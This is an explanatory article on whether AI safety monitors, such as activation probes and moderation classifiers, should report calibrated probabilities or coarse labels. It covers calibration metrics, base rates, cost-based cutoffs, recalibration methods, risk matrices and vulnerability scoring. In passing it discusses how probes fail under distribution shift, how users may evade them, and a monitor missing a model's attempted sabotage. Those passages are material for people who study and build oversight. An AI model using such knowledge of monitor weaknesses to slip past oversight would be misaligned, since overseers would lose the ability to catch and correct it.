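# When a safety diagnostic should report coarse categories instead of calibrated numbers

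## What safety diagnostics measure and how their results are reported

A safety diagnostic is a tool that produces evidence about whether an AI model, or its input or output text, is unsafe. Developers run some diagnostics on live conversations, to catch users who want help with a crime, and others on new models, to help decide whether to release them. Almost all diagnostics produce a number. People disagree about whether the person who acts on the result should see a probability of harm or a label such as low, medium or high.

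A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to each word). If a probe gives a conversation a score of 0.8, an overseer could read the score as a probability, meaning that about eighty of every hundred conversations with this score would be harmful. The overseer could also read it as a ranking, meaning only that this conversation is more suspicious than most. An overseer who believes the probability can weigh it against the harm of letting the conversation continue and the nuisance of stopping it, but one who believes only the ranking can do little more, without further evidence, than put this conversation ahead of one that scored 0.7.

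### Where the numbers come from

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) use the standard method for building a probe. They record the activations of one layer as the model processes labelled passages, then fit a logistic regression to those activations. A logistic regression multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which is why probe scores look like probabilities. Training pushes the scores towards the frequencies in the training data, but developers have to measure whether they match the frequencies anywhere else.

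Newer probes are more elaborate, but their output is used the same way. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues built at the company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and retains information from earlier tokens (the word fragments a model processes). It produces a harm score at every token and raises an alert the first time the score exceeds a cutoff.

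A similarity score is a number for how alike two models, datasets or inputs are. Some versions compare models' weights and activations, others only their answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compute theirs, called CAPA, from the probabilities that two models assign to the options of the same multiple-choice questions. They correct for the fact that good models agree simply by being right. Two models that are each 90% accurate, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). CAPA takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have remained:

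$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would. A CAPA of 0.8 therefore measures how much the models' mistakes overlap. It can't be read as an 80% chance of harm without a further study that links similarity to that harm.

An evaluation suite is a set of test tasks or prompts, and its result is usually the share of items on which the model gave the correct output. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways to read that figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of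 that population. NIST found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### What the user of a diagnostic sees

Commercial content filters already report results as numbers and as categories, sometimes together. For each type of harm, the filter described in Google's *Safety and content filters* returns a probability score and one of four levels. In Google's sample outputs, a score of 0.229 is labeled "negligible", 0.716 "medium" and 0.954 "high". Google describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, but the samples show eight. The customer chooses the level at which the filter blocks content.

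Google also returns a separate severity score, because a text can have a low probability of being harmful even though the potential harm is severe. Google's *Safety settings* page for developers who use the Gemini models compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might find the second more severe.

OpenAI offers a moderation service that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of content. In its guide, OpenAI describes the score as the model's "confidence", advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model. An earlier version of the reference stated more bluntly that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a user who quotes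 it in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*.

### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

A score can be very good at ranking cases by how unsafe they are even if it is inaccurate as a probability. In statistics, discrimination is the ability to rank unsafe cases above safe ones, and calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Four invented conversations are enough to show the difference.

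| Conversation | Truth | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| B | safe | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| C | unsafe | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | safe | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This example has four pairs of one unsafe and one safe conversation. The unsafe one scores higher in three of them (C scores below B), so AUROC is 0.75. Squaring every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75. But conversation C's score drops from 50% to 25%, and an overseer who reads the scores as probabilities of being unsafe would treat it quite differently.

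The same holds for any change that preserves the order. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a model returns slightly below 0.5 for every negative example and slightly above 0.5 for every positive one. The model ranks perfectly, but its probabilities are useless. Conversely, a diagnostic that gives every conversation the overall frequency of harm is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two conversations apart.

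*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 894 patients to test a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model had a high AUROC of 0.91, but the patients had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

To check calibration, an evaluator needs cases whose truth is known. The evaluator sorts them by stated probability, divides them into groups (often ten), and plots the share of unsafe cases in each group against the group's average stated probability. This is the calibration curve, and a well-calibrated diagnostic follows the diagonal. Expected calibration error boils the curve down to one number, the average gap between the two quantities, with each group weighted by its size:

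$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_k - f_k\bigr|$$

where $n_k$ of the $N$ cases fall in group $k$, $\bar p_k$ is their average stated probability and $f_k$ is the share that proved unsafe. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, and the weighting can hide the errors that matter most. Say 900 conversations have an average stated probability of 10% and 5% of them prove unsafe, while another 100 have an average of 80% and 60% prove unsafe. The expected calibration error is 6.5 percentage points. Among the conversations that an overseer would actually act on, the error is 20.

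The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for an unsafe case and 0 for a safe one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score measures discrimination and calibration together, so squaring the scores in the table worsens it from 0.235 to 0.252. It is hard to interpret without a baseline. Where 1% of cases are unsafe, a diagnostic that answers "1%" every time gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the diagnostic cannot tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

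### Rates and base rates

Once someone sets a cutoff, a diagnostic's detection rate is the share of unsafe cases above it, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases above it. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to spot conversations that could lead to significant harm. With the cutoff set at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they prompted or trained for the same task.

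Engineers also use the word "calibrate" for setting such a cutoff. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe catches 93.1% of harmful passages "when calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces". Calibration in this sense sets a false-alarm rate, and a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance that the passage is harmful.

To work out how many flagged cases are unsafe, the overseer needs the base rate as well as the detection and false-alarm rates. The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe where the diagnostic is used. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes. At that base rate, with a detection rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 98 of every 100 flags are correct. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30 of every 100 flags would be correct at the same two rates.

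Probabilities shift in the same way. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to convert a probability $p$ that is right at base rate $b$ into the probability $p'$ that is right at base rate $b'$. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose the probe in the opening example was perfectly calibrated on training data in which half the conversations were harmful. (Balanced training sets are common, and Tillman and Mossing always balance theirs.) A score of 0.8 then means the odds that a conversation is harmful are 4 to 1. In a service where 1% of conversations are harmful, the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of a little under 4%. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless conversations in the service each resemble their counterparts in training. There is good reason to doubt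 this when users are trying to evade the probe.

### From a probability to an action

Four per cent may still be plenty. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a case is unsafe with probability $p$, flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, because the flag is a mistake whenever the case is safe. Letting it pass costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and collecting the terms in $p$ gives

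$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Elkan derives a more general version in which correct decisions may also carry a loss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and correct decisions carry no loss, the cutoff is 1/100, or 1%. The overseer should then act even on some conversations that are very probably innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

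With these costs, the service where 1% of conversations are harmful should flag the conversation that scored 0.8. In a service where 0.1% are harmful, a conversation with the same score has about a 0.4% probability of being harmful and should pass.

The formula also works in reverse. *Resolving power* (2023) cites the statistician David Hand's result that choosing a cutoff is equivalent to specifying how bad one error is relative to the other. An overseer who stops every conversation scoring above 0.8, and treats the score as a probability, has in effect decided that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Few people in charge of a safety monitor would agree to that. If a score of 0.8 actually corresponds to a probability of 4%, the same cutoff implies that a miss is about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easier to defend.

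These calculations require an accurate $p$. If a diagnostic reports the square of the true probability, a conversation with a 5% chance of being harmful is scored at 0.25% and falls below the 1% cutoff. When a classifier ranks well but estimates probabilities badly, Elkan recommends finding by experiment the raw score that corresponds to the ideal cutoff. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that choosing the best cutoff this way amounts to recalibrating the model. An overseer can therefore make good decisions from an uncalibrated score, given enough labelled cases from the setting where the diagnostic will run.

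### What people do with the result

How much calibration matters depends on what the diagnostic is used for. One use is handling a single interaction as it happens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models. When a classifier flags an interaction, the developer may block the answer or steer the model towards a safer one, so a false alarm affects a real user. The developer can decide each conversation separately, which is the situation the cost formula describes.

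Choosing what to investigate is different, because reviewers' time is limited. If a team can read fifty conversations a day, a good ranking is enough to choose which fifty. Flores and colleagues likewise distinguish independent decisions from decisions under a fixed quota, and recommend different measures of quality for each.

McKenzie and colleagues built a system in which a probe that uses little compute scores every conversation and passes a fixed share of them to a language model that uses more. They wanted to pass on the cases about which the probe was least certain. They chose the scores nearest the median instead of those near 0.5, because their probes' calibration was imperfect and selecting around the median depends only on rank. In this system, a false alarm from the probe uses some computing time, and the user never notices it.

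Developers and regulators also rely on diagnostics such as capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). A monitor scores thousands of conversations, so its owner can count how many of those scored near 0.8 turned out badly. But each model is released only once, and no one has a hundred comparable releases with the same evaluation result to count.

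There are three main positions on what a diagnostic should report. Advocates of probabilities want a calibrated number, so that whoever bears the consequences can set the cutoff. Advocates of coarse categories argue that most scores are only good enough to sort cases into a few classes, such as pass, review and stop, and that a figure like 80% suggests a precision nobody has checked. Others would report the category with its measured error rate, so that the overseer knows how often "stop" is wrong without having to trust a probability for each case.

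## The case for reporting calibrated probabilities

Advocates of probabilities object that a label such as "medium" mixes two judgements: how likely harm is, and how much worse it would be to miss it than to raise a false alarm. A user who sees only the label can't separate them again. The argument goes as follows:

1. Whether to act on a case depends on how likely it is to be unsafe and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.
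2. A diagnostic provides evidence about the likelihood. It provides none about the costs, which depend on who is using it and for what.
3. Users of the same diagnostic have different costs.
4. To draw a boundary between two categories is to choose a cutoff, and each cutoff is right for only one ratio of costs.
5. So whoever draws the boundaries sets the ratio for everyone who sees only the label.

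Suppose a vendor's monitor labels a conversation "medium" when its probability of being harmful is between 1% and 10%. By the cutoff formula, the 1% boundary suits a customer for whom a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 10% boundary suits one for whom it is 9 times as bad. A customer for whom a miss is 19 times as bad should act above 5%, which falls inside the band.

Suppose the "medium" band holds 1,000 conversations, 800 with a 2% probability of being harmful and 200 with an 8% probability, so about 32 are harmful. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 19, the expected loss is 608 from letting them all pass and 968 from stopping them all. A customer who saw the probabilities would stop only the 200 at 8%, for a loss of 184 from false alarms and 304 from misses. The total of 488 is a fifth less than the best result possible with the label alone.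 The vendor loses nothing by reporting the probability, because any customer can convert it into a category. A customer given only "medium" can't tell whether the probability was 2% or 8%.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, points out that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings on the grids that organisations use to rate hazards. Cox advises using these grids only with "careful explanations of embedded judgments".

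The third premise doesn't always hold. A developer that runs its own monitor, knows how bad each kind of error would be and has only three possible actions needs only two thresholds, which it can set itself. The argument is stronger when one organisation produces the result and others act on it, as with a commercial content filter or the verbal risk labels in companies' safety reports.

### How much information categories discard

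The most direct measurement of the loss comes from political forecasting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One of the 380 questions was whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers sorted each forecast into a bin, replaced it with the bin's midpoint, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. With three equal bins, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

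| Average increase in Brier score | Seven unequal bins | Seven equal bins | Three equal bins | Two equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses are large partly because their Brier scores were already low. For example, rounding a forecast of 99% to 83.3% multiplies its squared error by almost 280 if the event happens. Still, the best forecasters clearly lost the most, with a median loss from three bins of 55% for superforecasters, compared with 7% for all forecasters together.

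The number of bins and where they fall both matter. The US Director of National Intelligence recommends the seven unequal bins to analysts. They are narrow at the extremes, with "remote" ending at 5%, and the average forecaster loses almost no accuracy by using them. Three equal bins would be a poor choice for a safety monitor, because nearly every conversation would fall into the lowest. A designer who knew how much harm each kind of error causes would put the boundaries elsewhere and lose less. The Brier score doesn't account for those harms, so an 11.8% increase doesn't mean that decisions would be 11.8% worse.

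One result shows that rounding probabilities into categories can help when people are overconfident. When ordinary forecasters gave their most extreme probabilities, below 15% or above 85%, rounding them into seven equal bins improved the median score by 0.5%, though it worsened the average. The median improvement was 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which punishes misplaced certainty more heavily.

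Coarsening can also do damage earlier, when the category is used in a further calculation. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) examines the practice in medical research of splitting a measurement such as age into "high" and "low". It cites an earlier result that splitting a normally distributed measurement at its median leaves 65% of the statistical efficiency, which is like discarding about a third of the data.

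They then reanalysed a drug trial in 207 patients with a chronic liver disease, 105 of whom died. A model that split age and bilirubin (a substance in the blood that rises when the liver fails) at their medians explained 47% of the variation in survival. Cutoffs chosen to fit the data raised this to 49%, and keeping both measurements continuous raised it to 61%. The fitted cutoffs were also unstable. When they randomly divided the patients into halves 50 times and looked for the best age cutoff in each half, 41 of the divisions gave a cutoff of about 52 years in one half and about 65 in the other. Whether a 60-year-old counted as old therefore depended on which half was used.

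Royston and colleagues accept that doctors need risk groups, but they advise keeping the measurements continuous in the model and categorising only the final risk score. They form four groups this way, with three-year survival ranging from about 25% to 90%. For an AI monitor with several stages, following their advice would mean passing a probe's score to the next stage instead of its flag. Medical researchers often categorise individual measurements instead. According to *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, 67 of 118 clinical prediction studies categorised at least one continuous predictor, and 56 of those 67 gave no reason.

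*Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much risk can vary among sepsis patients with the same score on SOFA-2, a points scale that doctors use to grade organ failure. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers trained 20 neural networks on 23,293 hospital admissions to predict death or discharge to a hospice from 43 routine measurements, and averaged the predictions into an index. They then tested the index on 23,333 other patients at three US health systems.

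At one of these systems, among patients with a SOFA-2 score of 3, 17.2% of those the index rated riskiest died or went to hospice. Among patients with a score of 11, who should be much sicker, 8.5% of those the index rated safest did. Among patients with the same SOFA-2 score, the index had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79.

This shows that one score can cover very different risks, but the improvement didn't come from finer reporting alone, since the index drew on far more measurements than SOFA-2. In a simulated shortage where critical care was available for about 80% of patients, using the index in place of SOFA-2 denied care to 15.5 fewer eventual survivors per 1,000 patients. The simulated hospitals sorted patients into four bands with both scores, so this gain came from better evidence about who was at risk and didn't require giving up categories. The index was also less steady, changing the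 decision for 2.7% to 3.9% of patients from one hour to the next, compared with 0.5% to 0.6% for SOFA-2.

### Combining labels

An overseer often has to combine several judgements, which is harder with labels than with numbers. Google's content filter, for example, returns separate scores for the probability and the severity of harm. An overseer could convert each score to a level and combine the two levels using a risk matrix, a table that gives a priority to every combination of likelihood and severity. Militaries, hospitals and construction firms all use risk matrices.

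Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One problem is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) rated twelve infections that patients might catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The risks that their matrix rated "low" varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3, measured as frequency times severity.

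A risk matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill is more severe, so the second leak is rated a high risk and the first a medium one. Over a week, though, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, compared with ten for the second.

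Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why moving the boundaries can't remove the problem. If risk is likelihood times severity, points of equal risk lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix have straight sides. When a curve passes through two neighbouring cells with different ratings, some cases in the lower-rated cell therefore have more risk than some in the higher-rated one.

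Cox showed that if every case in a risk matrix's top category ("red") must be riskier than every case in its bottom category ("green"), no red cell can share an edge with a green one, so the matrix needs at least three colours. Under two further consistency conditions, a three-by-three matrix with three colours can be coloured in only one way, with red in a single corner and green along the entire lowest row and column. A harm in the lowest likelihood band must then be green, however severe it is.

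The reversals are worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Suppose that likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and that they always add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.4 likelihood and 0.35 severity is low on both scales, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.14. A hazard with 0.1 likelihood and 0.65 severity is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it "medium", but its risk is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so an overseer would do better to rank them at random than to use the matrix.

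It is less clear how often risk matrices misrank risks in practice. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated in the transfusion data, yet the matrix ranked the real infections correctly. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversed ranking only after they added invented infections that fitted the same trend. They conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

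Some organisations number the levels and multiply them, which makes matters worse because the resulting ranking depends on which numbers they choose. Such labels form an ordinal scale, which records only the order of its levels. As Krisper points out, the numbers are placeholders for words, and nobody would try to multiply "high" by "moderate". If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, two mediums (2 × 2 = 4) outrank a low and a high (1 × 3 = 3). If they are 1, 2 and 5, which preserves the order equally well, the low and the high (5) outrank the two mediums (4).

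The same trouble arises when harm requires two things to go wrong, such as a model attempting sabotage and a monitor missing it. Suppose the two steps are independent and each has a "medium" probability, again meaning 1% to 10%. The probability of both then ranges from 0.01% (1% × 1%) to 1% (10% × 10%), a hundredfold difference. Only the very top of that range counts as medium, so a rule that two mediums make a medium would nearly always overstate the risk. Given probabilities of 2% and 5%, the overseer could multiply them to get 0.1%. If the steps aren't independent, the overseer needs to know how likely the second is once the first has happened, and a label doesn't provide that either.

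### Recalibrating a score

All of this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If the monitor reported 2% for conversations that prove harmful 8% of the time, the customer with a 5% cutoff might do better with an accurate "medium" label. The sepsis index ranked patients well at all three health systems, but Zhu and colleagues found that it also underestimated risk at the two that had not supplied its training data.

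Advocates of probabilities reply that if a diagnostic's scores rank cases well, they can be calibrated without changing the diagnostic. The developer learns a function that converts the scores into probabilities. There are two standard methods for learning this function.

Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt proposed in 1999, assumes that the function has an S shape. The developer first collects cases that played no part in training the diagnostic, records each one's raw score $s$ (for a probe, the sum before the sigmoid), and has reviewers label it safe or unsafe. The developer then fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

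$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. From then on, every new score goes through this formula.

Changing $b$ multiplies the odds of every case by the same amount, so the base-rate correction in the previous section is the special case where $a = 1$. That correction changed the odds for a probe score of 0.8 from 4 to 1 to 4 to 99. If the probe is also overconfident, the fitted $a$ will be less than 1, which moves the scores closer together. With $a = 0.5$ and the same $b$, the odds become 2 to 99, and the probability falls from just under 4% to just under 2%. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the cases stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

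Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The developer sorts the labelled cases from lowest to highest score and writes 1 for each unsafe case and 0 for each safe one. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the developer merges the cases into one group and gives each the group's average, and continues until the sequence never falls. Six cases labelled 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 get the probabilities 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.

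Isotonic regression produces a step function, so in effect it sorts cases into categories and reports the frequency of harm in each. It can fit shapes that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data. In the example, it assigns a probability of 100% based on two cases.

Both methods need labelled cases from the setting where the diagnostic will run, and these are expensive when harm is rare. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten harmful ones. Reviewers can label more of the high-scoring conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but they still need to label some low-scoring ones to estimate how much harm lies below the cutoff. Even a decent sample leaves considerable uncertainty. If 10 of 200 conversations at a certain score prove harmful, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 9%, so a customer whose cutoff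 is 5% still doesn't know whether to act.

### Calibration within groups

A recalibrated score can be right on average but wrong for whole classes of cases. For example, it might be too high for questions about chemistry and too low for questions about software. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that probabilities be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap.

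Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested multicalibration on predictions of whether a language model's answer is correct. They grouped answers by topic and by properties of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty.

The initial score comes from asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether its own answer was correct, and comparing the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". The algorithm then checks every combination of a group and a score level. For each one, it squares the gap between the score and the observed frequency of correct answers, then multiplies by the share of cases affected. It replaces the score with the observed frequency for the combination with the largest result, and repeats this until only small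 gaps remain.

They measured the Brier score on new questions from four benchmarks:

| Brier score (lower is better) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

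Ordinary recalibration accounts for the largest drop in Brier score, but the result is only slightly better than giving every answer the same probability. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that gave every answer an 83% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.139. Recalibration without groups achieved 0.137. It corrected the overall level of the scores, but the original scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration can't add information that a score lacks. The groups added information, and using both kinds of groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone.

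On the computer-security questions in MMLU, grouping answers by the model's reasoning revealed errors that calibration by topic had missed. After calibration by topic, answers with a stated confidence of 70% to 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and 74.7% correct. But when the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Confidence was too high in the first group and too low in the second, so the errors cancelled out in the average. The sample is small, with only 53 answers in the second group.

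Fedorova and colleagues also applied the method to detecting unsafe responses, using the public dataset BeaverTails. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score there too, so the repair isn't limited to factual questions, at least when the developer has plenty of labelled examples. But a benchmark is an easier test than a live service, where users may change their behaviour to avoid detection.

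The researchers consider the method's main limitation to be its need for representative labelled data. Their correctness predictors that used reasoning groups transferred well between benchmarks, but each still did best on the benchmark it was fitted to. They suggest that a developer without labels could cautiously use another language model to produce them, though its judgements may differ from people's. If that model misses the same harms as the monitor, the recalibrated probabilities will be too low, and a calibration curve drawn from the same labels won't show the error.

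## The case for reporting coarse categories

An overseer with no labelled cases from the live service can't check whether events scored at 8% happen 8% of the time, or recalibrate the score if they don't. Advocates of coarse categories think this overseer should see only a label, such as pass, review or stop. They argue that a score can rank cases correctly even when its probabilities are wrong, that few decisions need more than a cutoff, that people trust decimals more than they should, and that outsiders can audit a rule fixed in advance.

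### Rankings and distorted scores

Suppose three conversations have a 1%, 5% and 30% chance of being harmful, and a probe scores them at 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95. The scores are far too high as probabilities, but they rank the conversations correctly. A label such as "among the riskiest 1% of today's traffic" depends only on that ranking, so it needs no calibration.

A label based on a fixed cutoff depends on the probe's calibration. If the overseer wants to stop conversations with at least a 10% chance of harm and sets the cutoff at 0.10, this probe stops all three, and two of the three labels are wrong. Flagging a fixed share of traffic avoids the problem, but that share stays the same on a day when attacks are ten times as common.

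The order can also change under distribution shift, when the cases a diagnostic is used on differ from those its developers tuned it on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, reports a severe example. The researchers trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used separate data to set one cutoff per probe, then tested the probes on other short prompts and on very long ones, which they made by adding whole code repositories to a request.

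| Probe | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| One maximum-based probe | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so a long prompt dilutes a harmful request. The maximum-based probe uses the highest token scores, so a longer prompt is more likely to score high by accident. With the attention probe, most long attacks scored below the cutoff and a few harmless short prompts scored above it, so ranking them together by score would have put those harmless prompts ahead of most of the long attacks.

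Coarse labels don't protect against this. The developer needs either labelled long prompts or a better probe. The selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which kept its errors on long prompts low without any long prompts in training.

### Decisions with only a few possible actions

If an overseer reviews every conversation with more than a 5% chance of harm, it doesn't matter whether a conversation has a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The diagnostic only has to put each case on the right side of the cutoff. A developer with 500 labelled conversations can then concentrate them near the cutoff instead of spreading them across the whole range of scores.

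This works for one organisation with one set of costs, but not for customers who need different cutoffs. Advocates of categories reply that users can share the evidence and each apply their own rule for acting on it. Computer security has a detailed system of this kind, and two competing systems that report numbers.

### Three ways to rate a software flaw

Security teams learn of far more software vulnerabilities than they have time to fix. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each from 0 to 10 and attaches a label, such as "medium" for scores from 4.0 to 6.9 and "critical" for scores of 9.0 or more. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst answers a few questions to reach a recommended action.

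SSVC grew out of a critique of CVSS that Jonathan Spring and four colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published in 2018. According to CERT/CC (2022), the university's centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, one of their main objections was that the inputs to CVSS are rankings and so can't meaningfully be combined by arithmetic. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that "Decisions are not numbers" and adds that the maintainers of CVSS have never justified its formula, either formally or with data.

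A flaw in some Medtronic insulin pumps, catalogued as CVE-2018-14781, shows the difference. An attacker close to the patient can record the remote control's radio signal and replay it, which makes the pump deliver an unwanted dose. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas in version 3 of CVSS. For a flaw like this one, which affects only the vulnerable device, the score is the sum of two parts:

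$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \bigl(1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr)$$

The first four inputs describe how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access it needs and whether a user must help. The other three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the pump, the attacker must be nearby (0.62) and the attack is complex (0.44), but it needs no prior access and no help from the user (0.85 each), so exploitability is 1.62. The attack damages only integrity (0.56), so impact is 3.60. The sum rounds up to 5.3, or "medium", but the formula has no term for the death of a patient.

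Spring and colleagues apply SSVC to the same flaw from the point of view of a fictional hospital. They found no reported attacks, but the technique is standard, so they class exploitation as "proof of concept". Exposure is "small" because the attacker must usually be within radio range. The hospital would lose an essential function but could continue its overall mission. The effect on safety is "hazardous", since a badly wrong dose can kill within hours. These answers lead to "out-of-cycle", which means the hospital should act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, instead of waiting for scheduled maintenance.

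EPSS would be a poor guide for this hospital. In the version that CERT/CC reviewed in 2022, "exploited" meant that an intrusion-detection system on one of the contributing networks had raised an alert. Only about a tenth of catalogued vulnerabilities had a signature that could trigger an alert, and a radio attack at a patient's side would not show up on those networks. A low probability could be perfectly calibrated for such alerts and still be of little use for judging the danger to patients. EPSS has had two new versions since, but Hellsten and colleagues still report very low scores for equipment in power substations, which they attribute to criminals having little to gain from attacking it.

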